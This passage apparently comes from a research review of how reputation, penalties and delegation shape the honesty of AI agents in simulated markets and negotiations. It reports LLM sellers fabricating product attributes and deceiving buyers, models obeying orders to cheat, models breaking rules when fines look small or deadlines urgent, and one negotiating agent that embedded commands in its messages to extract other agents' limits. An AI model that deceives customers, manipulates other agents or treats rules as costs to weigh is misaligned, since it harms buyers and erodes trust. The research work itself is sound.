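The constant *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty. The tolerance *τ* is the rate of complaints a seller can receive without penalty, set slightly above what an honest seller would receive by mistake. Honest sellers drew complaints from about 5 percent of buyers, and the tolerance was about 7.5 percent. Without it, mistaken complaints would keep lowering honest sellers' ratings, and a penalty strong enough to deter liars would hurt honest sellers too. Honest sellers lost 9 percent of their sales under a strong flat penalty, 4 percent under three other rating methods, and none under the penalty with a tolerance.

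The factor *λ* makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers scrutinise them less. Cripps and colleagues identified this weakness, in which customers attribute a trusted seller's bad result to chance. Yang and colleagues assumed that misled buyers are 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest, so *λ* is 3.6. If 17.5 percent of buyers complain, a seller with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28*c*, while one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c*.

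A real platform could estimate the tolerance from the sellers with the fewest complaints, if enough sellers are nearly honest. But it could not tell from complaints alone how many misled buyers stay silent, so it would have to guess *λ* or audit some sales. The penalty also stops working when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, which is likely for credence goods.

A merchant could still cheat by fabricating just enough claims to stay below the tolerance, which would mislead about 2.3 percent of buyers. When the researchers told language models to try this, the models exceeded the tolerance, fabricating 47 to 77 percent of their added claims, and lost their good ratings. A more capable model might judge the limit better.

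### What changed the merchants' listings

Yang and colleagues compared four groups over six rounds to test whether the penalty changed how merchants behaved. All merchants could see their own rating and sales.

| Could the rating fall? | Note to the merchant | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | Neutral | Within 4 percentage points of the baseline |
| Yes | Neutral | About the same as with a neutral note and no penalty |
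| Yes | About the loss | 17 to 62 points lower than with a neutral note and no penalty |

The note about the loss appeared only after a merchant's rating had fallen. The neutral note, a placebo, was a request to review how the merchant had organised and worded its listings. It appeared in the same rounds as the loss note did for a matching merchant. Both notes therefore interrupted merchants equally often, so any difference in their effects came from their content.

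The penalty alone hardly changed merchants' behavior; they lost reputation and sales but kept inventing attributes. When the note about the loss stayed in place after a merchant's rating first fell, fabrication dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, which had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed models. The 95 percent confidence intervals were three or four points either side. By the end, about 16 percent of Gemma's added claims and 20 percent of Llama's were false. When the note appeared only in the round after a rating fell, merchants improved briefly but started inventing attributes again once their ratings recovered.

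Describing the rating rule to merchants was not enough to stop them from making false claims. In a further test, merchants read in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Under the penalty, they blamed a fall in rating or sales on a claim they had added in 27 to 69 percent of their explanations, yet about half of their added claims were still false. With the note about the loss, they did so in 62 to 80 percent of explanations, and fabrication fell to between 6 and 31 percent.

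Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest and were not simply obeying instructions, but the wording of the note makes this doubtful. The note never mentioned honesty, but it included the warning "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and an order to reverse the change. The placebo contained no such order, so the experiment cannot separate a reaction to lost sales from obedience to a well-timed instruction. The researchers also report that when a note of this kind appeared in every round, merchants became honest even if their ratings could not fall. The experiment does show that a falling rating had little effect until software turned it into a specific instruction.

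### A market where bad ratings cost nothing

Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate a market with ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. A high-quality item cost the seller $4 and sold for $8. A low-quality item cost $2 and sold for $3, or for $8 if the seller passed it off as high quality. Sellers therefore earned $4 from an honest high-quality sale and $6 from a deceptive sale. Buyers rated each purchase with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sellers were told that a better rating might attract more buyers.

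With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales per run were deceptive. When sellers could also put down an $8 deposit on a claim of high quality, deceptive sales fell to 14 of 462, and buyers' total gains nearly doubled. With a deposit at stake, sellers earn less from deception than from honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. GPT-4o could read this penalty in its instructions, without having to predict how a bad rating might affect later sales.

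Bad ratings could not reduce a seller's profit in this market, because buyers had enough money to buy every item and the platform fixed all prices. A seller that understood this and cared only about profit would have cheated every time. Yet 87 percent of sales were honest with ratings alone, perhaps because the sellers expected ratings to matter or because of how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o. The comparison therefore shows that deposits helped, but not how well ratings work when they affect sales.

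Lei and colleagues also asked sellers hypothetical questions about when they would exploit buyers' trust. They always planned to cheat in the last round. In 63 percent of answers they favoured taking a new identity to escape bad reviews, and in 43 percent they favoured selling low-quality goods before buyers had any record to consult. In only 16 percent did they favour cheating while ratings were delayed. In 23 percent they favoured cutting prices to build a reputation quickly, possibly to exploit it later, although sellers in this market could not set prices.

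Some of this matched what sellers did. They reset their identities about 11 times per run, and when reasoning about deceptive listings, they discussed deception more openly in rounds eight to ten. But low-quality production had peaked in the first round. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of models that cheat on assigned tasks, also found that a model's answer to a hypothetical question did not predict its behaviour.

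### Three routes from lost business to better conduct

Lost business can change an agent's conduct in three ways. The model may infer during a task that cheating reduces sales. The operator may notice the losses and change the agent's instructions or model. Or the developer may train models in simulated markets where cheating lowers later earnings, so that they learn to deal honestly.

In the clearest test of whether a model makes the connection itself, Yang's merchants with a penalty and a neutral note mostly did not make it. Tewolde and colleagues ran cooperation games that included newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, models averaged 0.59 when they kept the same partner, 0.32 when partners changed but each new partner's past actions were visible, and 0.23 when they could also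 see the histories of earlier partners. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good record brought little reward.

The note about the loss is closer to what an operator might do, since software outside the model detects the fall and prompts the agent to change. An operator can also switch models. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually moved to whichever model earned more. When agents kept the same partners, average payoffs rose from 59 to 99 percent of the cooperative level. They could not run this simulation for agents that changed partners and relied on reputation.

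An operator may instead respond to a bad rating by changing the agent's name, a tactic called whitewashing. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest principal ran several seller identities. Whenever an identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the principal replaced it with a new one starting at 0.8. When it controlled nine of the twelve sellers, the principal took 10 to 17 percent of the market's revenue. The researchers wrote whitewashing into the simulation, so the result shows how much it can earn but not how often operators would choose it.

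Training can make sellers less honest if it rewards sales and false claims have no later consequences. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit in one-off bargains. The trained seller's honesty fell by up to 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models on simulated customers' choices between sales pitches. Rewarding sales alone slightly increased misrepresentation, from 0.91 to as much as 1.43 percent of pitches for Qwen3-8B and from 2.28 to as much as 2.60 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

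Karten and colleagues had more success training a model on a score for the health of the whole market, but they trained buyers and price-setting firms, not sellers who could lie about quality. None of these three experiments involved training a seller whose later sales depended on its rating. A developer that tried this would probably need to catch cheating often. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), frequent audits with mild fines during training worked better than rare audits with severe fines, even though the expected fine was the same. A model might therefore learn little about honesty in a simulated market where buyers seldom notice shams, even if it lost a lot of business when they did.

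### Honesty when nobody is watching

An agent that is honest only to protect its rating has no reason to be honest when cheating is unlikely to affect that rating. At a price of 10 and *d* = 0.9, a calculating data-checking agent will cheat whenever it expects buyers to notice fewer than about 14 percent of shams, because cheating then saves more than it risks in future business. An agent trained to value honest work would still check the file. Yang's merchants whose ratings could not fall had neither that training nor an effective instruction, and they kept inventing attributes.

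Telling an agent about a weak penalty can make its conduct worse. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier under a law that required certified ones, which cost at least $2,400 more than the cheapest alternative. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when its prompt contained only the rule, and when the prompt added that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. It complied only 34 percent of the time when the prompt said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The small fine seems to have led the model to treat the rule as an expense to weigh against the savings. An operator could cause the same problem by telling its agent exactly how little a complaint will hurt its rating.

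Other models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, always complied, both with the rule alone and when it carried a small fine. But when Okamoto and colleagues worded the law less forcefully, kept the small fine and added an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9 percent or less in all twelve models. An explicit order to obey the law whatever the user asked brought Qwen back to 100 percent, but most of the others still broke the rule more than half the time. A marketplace that tests sellers with undercover purchases should include rush orders, because an agent that passes an ordinary test may still break rules when a customer is in a hurry.

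## How delegation can shield the person behind the agent

When an agent cheats a customer, lost business can improve the agent's conduct only if the loss falls on someone who controls the agent. A firm that persuades customers to blame its AI may keep both the money and its reputation. Using an agent can also make people more willing to cheat.

The discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest can discourage people from cheating for profit, even if nobody would find out. So can blame from others, which can lead to punishment or lost business. Delegation can weaken both deterrents. A principal who asks only for high profits doesn't have to think about how the agent earns them, and a cheated customer may direct their anger at the agent. Reputation has less force if principals face less blame, and if they also feel less discomfort, it has to restrain people whose conscience used to be enough.

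### Letting someone else be selfish

People used human delegates in this way long before AI. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone else to decide. Recipients received significantly less when delegates decided, often close to nothing. Principals tended to choose the delegates who gave the least, so they could keep the money without refusing to share it themselves.

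Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how delegating a choice affects the punishment for an unfair outcome. Groups of four divided 20 points. Player A could give everyone 5, choose an unfair split of 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two, or leave the choice to B. One of the other two could then give up a point to take away up to 7 points from other players. In a separate version, A could leave the choice to a die with a 40 percent chance of producing the unfair split.

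| How the unfair split came about | Average points A lost | Average points B lost |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A left the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A left the choice to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B cut A's punishment by more than two thirds. The die cut it by only about a third, from the 4.64 points A lost in that version by choosing the unfair split directly. Players seemed to understand the advantage of delegating, since 56 percent of A players left the choice to B when receivers could punish, compared with 17 percent when receivers could not. Delegating earned A an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Over ten rounds with changing groups, delegation became more common, and receivers did not learn to punish A more for it.

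An AI agent chooses how to act, as B does, but many people may think that a machine, like the die, cannot deserve punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure divides responsibility according to how much each player's move raised the chance of the unfair split, and assigns none to luck. By this measure, a person who delegates is fully responsible if receivers are certain that the delegate will choose the unfair split. A principal is therefore better shielded from blame when others find the agent's behaviour hard to predict.

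The die gave weaker protection, but a player could still gain from using it. A player who secretly knew that the die would produce the unfair split would keep about 6 points after punishment, more than the 4.8 from choosing the fair split.

### What people ask machines to do

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied the moral discomfort of cheating with a common cheating task. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

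Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. They instructed the program in one of three ways:

| Who reported, and how | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program, following a rule that the participant wrote for each number | About 75% |
| A program, trained on honest or dishonest examples that the participant chose | About 50% |
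| A program, given a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second study, where participants could choose whether to delegate and about half did. Köbis and colleagues think delegation reduced honesty because examples and goals let people obtain a dishonest report without spelling out the lie. But honesty also fell among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, and participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern. The evidence that delegation increased requests for cheating is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it did.

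The 15 percent figure also depends on a strict definition, which counted participants as honest only if they chose full accuracy on a dial with seven settings. The main findings held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead. However, the stakes were tiny, and dishonesty took money only from the research budget. People might hesitate more before using an agent to cheat a customer.

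Most people instruct today's agents in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 participants to write instructions for both a human and a machine delegate. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules. Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people.

When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98 percent of the time in one set of tests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 percent. Many human delegates reported the rolls honestly instead, even though they earned money for following instructions.

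In a second task, which involved taxes, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Principals wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of income on average, slightly less than the 85.0 percent they wanted from human delegates. The models obeyed about 60 percent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human delegates obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating.

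A human delegate's conscience can thus protect someone the principal wants to cheat, and replacing that delegate with an obedient model removes the protection. Köbis and colleagues tried to restore it with three warnings: a general appeal to fairness, a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. The ban worked best, but it stopped most cheating by all four models in the die-roll task only when it came at the end of the principal's message. A dishonest principal would leave it out, so the operator or marketplace would have to add it to every such message.

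These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Okamoto and colleagues' tests of models under weak penalties give some reason to doubt this, but nobody in those tests openly asked the models to cheat.

Köbis and colleagues also let principals choose a delegate after seeing its past reports. Principals preferred dishonest delegates and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Principals who want to cheat could therefore find a dishonest agent through the same public record that buyers use to avoid one.

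Delegation can make people behave worse, but *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made them behave better in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list it as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

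### Whether people blame the principal anyway

Other experiments suggest that delegating to AI does little to shield people from blame. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to judge ways of dividing £10 between two people. Some participants judged decisions made by one of the two people, while others judged decisions that this person had delegated to a language model. Participants earned a bonus for giving the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought others would consider acceptable.

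Participants judged eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when the model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rating fell by 0.10 for giving the other person nothing, 0.21 for giving £4 and 0.20 for an equal split. Since even the equal split was rated lower, people seem to have objected to delegating the decision as well as to unfairness. In a second experiment, Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing. Overall, they considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but the difference was significant only for offers that gave the other side more than half of the money. It was not significant for low offers, so the experiment does not clearly show that people would punish unfairness more, or less, when it came through a model.

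In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) measured punishment with real money. Decision-makers either kept 100 points or kept 60 and gave 40 to a charity. Some had first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person. Then 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took 3 from the decision-maker.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish selfish people who had received no advice, 4.33 if an AI had recommended the selfish choice, and 4.35 if a person had. Advice to be selfish therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from an AI or a person. Evaluators spent more, about 6 points, to punish selfish people who had ignored advice to be generous. They held selfish people more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but did not punish them more.

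The decision-makers in that experiment still made the choice themselves, so they had less blame to shift than in Bartling and Fischbacher's game. Neither Leib and colleagues nor Niszczota and Antoniou let people punish a principal for a choice that an AI agent had made.

Two studies of imagined cases come closer to that situation, but with conflicting results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had people read about two-member bank teams that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants, without revealing which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, people gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that team member. The apparent reason was that they thought the AI had less freedom to act.

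In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts to make money for its user, and they made it clear who had decided what. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked it only to make money, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI.

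People blamed the user even less when the story included other possible culprits. Adding a developer that had skipped security tests reduced the blame on the user but left the blame on the AI about the same. When the story described the AI as a language model directing a separate tool, the blame on a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. This leniency is reasonable because that user's request was innocent, but a principal who expects the agent to cheat can make the same request.

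### How a principal could profit

Suppose a firm sells data checks through an agent and tells it to maximise the profit on each job. The agent starts skipping records. When a customer complains, the firm blames the AI company and replaces the agent.

Buyers may accept this explanation. If buyers who trace a sham to the firm's agent have a 30 percent chance of leaving and otherwise forgive the firm, the lowest honest price at *d* = 0.9 rises from 6.56 to 7.85 when they notice every sham. When they notice one in four, it rises from 8.22 to 13.41, which is more than the check is worth to them. The 30 percent is close to the share of punishment that stayed with player A after A delegated to B, although nobody has shown that customers forgive firms at the same rate.

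The explanation can be valuable even if it works only once. A firm whose customers notice one sham in four can sell four shams on average before it has to replace the agent. Companies already pay people for a similar service. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that offers temporary executives who make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that their successors can start without the resentment. Replacing an AI agent is likely to cost much less than hiring such an executive.

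A firm that benefits from such an excuse also has a reason not to look closely at its agent's work. If it finds the skipped records, it must either give up the savings or knowingly cheat. The firm can avoid that choice by giving the agent a vague goal and little supervision.

Buyers can defeat this strategy without deciding who deserves blame, because they only need to predict how the firm's next job will go. If the firm gives a new agent the same goal, the new agent will probably skip records too, and a sensible buyer will go elsewhere. The punishment experiments may overstate how well the excuse works on customers deciding whether to buy again, because the people in them had no further business with one another.

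But the excuse is sometimes true. A developer may have changed the model without telling the firm, in which case replacing the agent could solve the problem. Buyers need evidence to tell such a firm from one that wanted its agent to cheat.

### Sending the loss back to the principal

A marketplace can count complaints against the principal as well as the agent, so replacing the agent does not clear the record. A firm that already trades under its own name loses little privacy this way, although competitors may learn how much business it does. An individual shopper could lose much more, since stores might treat the record like a credit rating, even if the agent caused the disputes without the shopper's knowledge. A signed summary of proven complaints would reveal less, but shoppers would also need a way to challenge mistakes.

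Disclosing the principal's instructions addresses vague goals more directly. An order to skip half of every file would refute the firm's claim that the model was at fault, while an order to check every record would support it. But full disclosure to counterparts would be unfair to honest principals, because instructions often contain the most they are willing to pay or personal details such as a medical reason for a trip. The principal could instead deposit a sealed copy that an arbitrator opens only after a complaint. An instruction to maximise profit would still reveal little about what the principal expected. For tasks where cheating is easy, a marketplace could require principals to state specific rules, since far more of Köbis and colleagues' participants were honest when they had to do so.

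Revealing only that an AI is acting for someone gives up less privacy but is probably less effective. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people delegated 38 percent of decisions to an AI when others could see this, and 42 percent when others could not.

The law can also hold principals liable for what their agents do, whatever the instructions said, so a vague goal would not protect them. A firm held liable for a supplier's fault can try to recover the money from the supplier. Courts have already refused to accept AI use as a complete excuse in their own proceedings. Leib and colleagues describe an attorney who relied on AI tools and filed documents containing false information in October 2024, and a judge recommended a $15,000 fine. Other lawyers have been fined as little as $1,000 for similar conduct.

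To hold a principal liable, a cheated buyer must be able to find the principal and prove what happened. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. But logs of an agent's instructions and actions may also contain customers' files and the principal's private plans, and someone has to store them for as long as a buyer can sue. An insurer could compensate the buyer and then collect from the principal without revealing the principal's name to the buyer, but the insurer would still need the name and access to the logs.

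## A reputation for hard bargaining beside one for honesty

A good reputation earns money because it changes what other people do, and honesty is only one trait with that effect. A data-checking agent could also profit from a reputation for never lowering its price, since buyers who believe it will stop haggling. In 1982, the same small group of economists modelled both kinds of reputation with the same method.

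### The chain store that fights

A chain store has a monopoly in a series of towns. In each town, one rival decides whether to open a shop, and the chain then either shares the market or starts a price war. These are the payoffs that Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, used, with *a* greater than 1 and *b* between 0 and 1:

| What happens in the town | Rival | Chain |
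|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | *a* |
| The rival enters and the chain shares | *b* | 0 |
| The rival enters and the chain fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

A price war costs the chain 1, so it makes sense only if it scares off rivals in later towns. The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that a price war can't deter them if everyone knows the payoffs and the number of towns. The chain has no reason to fight in the last town, so by backward induction it never fights and every rival enters.

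Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars and always fights. If that chance is 10 percent and *b* = 1/2, the game goes as follows.

1. An ordinary chain that shares a market even once reveals that it is ordinary. Every later rival enters, and the chain earns nothing more.
2. While many towns remain, an ordinary chain would therefore fight anyone who entered. Rivals expect this and stay out, so no price war takes place.
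3. With *n* towns left, a rival stays out if it thinks the chance that the chain always fights is above *bⁿ*. This threshold is 6.25 percent with four towns left and 12.5 percent with three, so the first rival to enter is the one in the third-to-last town.
4. An ordinary chain fights that rival a third of the time. If it does, the next rival puts the chance that the chain always fights at 25 percent and is indifferent between entering and staying out.

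In a series of 20 towns, the chain keeps the first 17 to itself without a fight. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps rivals out while more than ten towns remain.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) shows the same pattern for a firm that always loses money by fighting but that rivals suspect of following a fixed rule. It also shows that a firm will pay more for such a reputation if it can use it more often. An agent that conducts thousands of negotiations under one name could use it far more often than a shopkeeper. The general guarantee for patient players also applies, because it covers whatever conduct a player would most like to commit to, honest or not.

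### When both sides can hold out

A rival that provokes a price war loses money, but a buyer who asks an agent for a discount may lose only time, since the buyer can still pay full price later. The outcome then depends on who gives in first.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two bargainers who are dividing a pie and together demand more than the whole of it. Each may be obstinate, meaning it will never accept less than it demanded. A flexible bargainer pretends to be obstinate for as long as that benefits it. Abreu and Gul proved that when both sides can make offers often, the bargaining becomes a waiting contest, because a bargainer who shows flexibility soon has to accept the other side's demand.

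Let one player demand *x* and the other demand *y*, and let *r* be the rate at which delay eats into the second player's payoff. By giving in now, the second player gets 1 − *x*. Waiting a moment longer costs it *r*(1 − *x*), but it gains *x* + *y* − 1 if the first player gives in meanwhile. The two balance when the first player gives in at the rate

*r*(1 − *x*)/(*x* + *y* − 1).

The second player would wait if the first gave in faster than this, and would have no reason to wait if the first gave in more slowly.

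When both players demand 0.6 of the pie and each round of delay reduces the pie's value by 1 percent, each side gives in at a rate of 2 percent per round. A flexible player expects 0.4, the amount it could have had by giving in at the start. Together the two expect at most 0.8, so at least a fifth of the pie is lost, almost all of it to delay. If each side has a 10 percent chance of being obstinate, pairs that agree take about 24 rounds on average, and 1 percent of pairs never agree.

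If a data check costs the seller 6 and is worth 12 to the buyer, they have 6 to share. A seller who wants 60 percent of that asks for 9.60, and a buyer who wants 60 percent offers 8.40. They could settle at 9 immediately and gain 3 each, but if they hold out, they expect only 2.40 each.

### Looking more obstinate than the other side

The contest changes if one side seems more likely to be obstinate. The other side then gives in at the very start with some probability. If their demands and patience are equal, that probability is 1 minus the ratio of the two chances of obstinacy, according to a formula in Levin's lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006). With both sides demanding 0.6, it gives these results for a flexible agent and a flexible buyer:

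| Chance that the agent is obstinate | Chance that the buyer is obstinate | Buyer gives in at once | Agent's average share | Buyer's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 1% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The buyer's share is the same in every row. The agent's reputation leaves the buyer no worse off than an even contest would, because the agent's gain comes from avoiding delay. But the buyer gets 0.10 less than it would from an even split.

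Greater patience has the same effect. If both sides have a 1 percent chance of being obstinate but the agent loses half as much from delay as the buyer does, the buyer again gives in at once 90 percent of the time. Software can easily keep a thousand negotiations open, although its principal may be in a hurry. Abreu and Gul also found that delay disappears as obstinacy becomes very unlikely, provided that each side has many possible demands to choose from. Each side's share then depends on its relative patience, and a side that is twice as patient as the other gets about two thirds.

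A person who promises not to budge may still give in because they get tired or feel sorry for the other side. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) note in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that AI agents can remain dominant even when they face emotional appeals. An operator could go further by putting a minimum price into the ordinary software around the model and using attestation to prove that it is there. A few lines of code would then make it nearly certain that the agent won't budge. But buyers can do the same. If the seller's software blocks any price below 9.60 and the buyer's blocks any price above 8.40, they will never trade, and they lose the whole gain of 6 from trading.

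People use obstinacy strategically. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, put obstinate players into a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's game and found that participants imitated them. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, report that the participants also made more aggressive demands and bargained for longer than the theory predicts.

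In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's own model, a public reputation for toughness can hurt the bargainer who has it. A central player bargains with two opponents at once, and everyone sees who gives in. Giving in to one opponent reveals that the central player is flexible, so it has to give in to the other as well. This makes no difference if the central player seems at least as obstinate as each opponent. If it seems more obstinate than one but less than the other, it earns less than it would in two separate negotiations, and the weaker opponent can gain.

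A data-checking agent could face this problem if it negotiated with a stubborn large customer and a small one at the same time. If it gave the large customer a discount, the small one would learn that the price was negotiable. Hiding who gave in would not fully solve the problem, because news that the agent had reached a deal would still suggest that it was flexible.

### Toughness without lies

Trust scores like the ones that Sarker and colleagues' agents carried from one negotiation to the next should not fall just because an agent bargains hard, since refusing to lower a price deceives nobody. An agent can insist on 9.60 and then honestly check every record, or readily accept 8.40 and then dishonestly skip half the file.

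A flexible player in Abreu and Gul's model pretends to be obstinate just by repeating its demand. But an agent lies if it calls 9.60 its final offer while planning to accept less, or invents higher costs to justify the price. If the lie wins a better price, the agent has cheated. An honest agent can protect its position by declining to reveal its limit.

A record of telling the truth can make an agent a stronger bargainer. A buyer who hears that a price of 9.60 is final can accept and gain 2.40, or hold out and gain 3.60 if the agent was bluffing and nothing if it wasn't. Accepting is better if the chance that the offer is really final is at least one in three. The buyer therefore does better to accept if the agent has kept to nine of its last ten final offers, but not if it habitually bluffs. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* analyses a negotiator whose reputation for obstinacy backs up a threat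 to leave. The resulting deal is efficient and favours the side that can set the deadline.

Hard bargaining can also help keep an agent honest by preserving the price premium. If buyers notice one sham in five and *d* = 0.9, the lowest price for a data check that gives an agent a reason to stay honest is 8.78. An agent that buyers can always push down to 8.40 earns too little, while one that holds out for 9.60 earns enough.

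The two reputations conflict when a lie would help the agent bargain. Only the agent's side knows the lowest price it would accept, so a buyer rarely catches a lie about it, and a record of completed work will not reveal one. The agent may expose the lie if it later sells the same service to someone else for less than its claimed minimum.

An agent also loses money by keeping its threats truthful. If it makes a final offer of 9.60 and the buyer proposes 8.40 instead, keeping its word means turning down a profit of 2.40, and the buyer misses a gain of 3.60. An honest agent should therefore call few offers final. The chain store could fight every rival because it expected hardly any to enter, but an agent may meet many buyers who haven't seen its record or who are just as stubborn.

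Buyers of data checks can also leave, since they can usually find a softer seller, whereas Abreu and Gul's bargainers have nobody else to deal with. A seller that holds out for 9.60 earns 3.60 per job, compared with 2.40 at a price of 8.40, so holding out is worthwhile only if the seller keeps at least two thirds of its customers. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite earlier work by Compte and Jehiel in which being tough is not necessarily profitable when bargainers have other options.

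### What happened when agents bargained

The largest test of bargaining styles among AI agents is a competition that MIT researchers helped to run. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o Mini. Each agent negotiated with every other one over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, in about 120,000 negotiations overall.

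The researchers had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest), then compared the scores with the results.

| | Deals reached | Value claimed when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer agents | More | Less |
| More dominant agents | No clear difference | More |

In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, warmer agents earned more overall because they reached deals more often. Dominant agents claimed more of the value in those deals but created less of it. The participants chose their own instructions for the agents, so warm agents may also have differed from cold ones in other ways.

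The agent that claimed the most value slipped commands into its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed for terms close to their limits. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4 percent. The best agent overall prepared carefully before each negotiation and guarded its own plans. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how counterparts felt afterwards, so an agent could bargain well without alienating its counterparts.

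The competition studied single encounters, so these ratings had no effect on later deals. In a real market, later counterparts could avoid the trickster or screen its messages. But a buyer might also give a poor rating simply because they disliked paying the full price. To reward honesty, a marketplace should therefore ask buyers whether they received what the agent promised, separately from how they felt about the bargaining.

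Newer models have recognisable bargaining styles even without such instructions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models each conduct 1,800 price negotiations with a programmed counterpart. They identified five styles, including opening high and holding firm, accepting quickly, and mostly refusing. No model changed its style when the counterpart behaved differently. The table covers negotiations in which a profitable deal was possible.

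| Model | Deals reached | Share of the gains when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 52.2% | 36% |

GPT-4o Mini turned down many good deals and still got poor terms in the rest, so frequent refusals don't show that an agent bargains well. The MIT competition also used this model, and warmth may have helped there partly by offsetting its tendency to refuse good deals. GLM-5.1 held out for the best terms, but when no profitable deal existed, it sometimes made offers beyond its own limit. A counterpart would therefore have been wrong to treat its firm opening as a fixed limit.

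Hard bargaining worked well against these models. Most earned least from the counterpart that bargained hard, and friendly messages could also lead them to concede too much. If a model's style is this stable, a counterpart that recognises the model can predict how easily it will give in, even if the agent has no track record. But an operator can change the style with instructions, as the competition's participants did.

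*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and custom-built statistical agents in a game in which players traded coloured chips. The statistical agents made selfish offers that the other agents often rejected, yet their groups achieved 74 to 80 percent of the possible gains, more than groups of people or language models. GPT-4o made generous offers that other copies of it usually accepted. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment does not show how much a selfish agent would take from a generous one.

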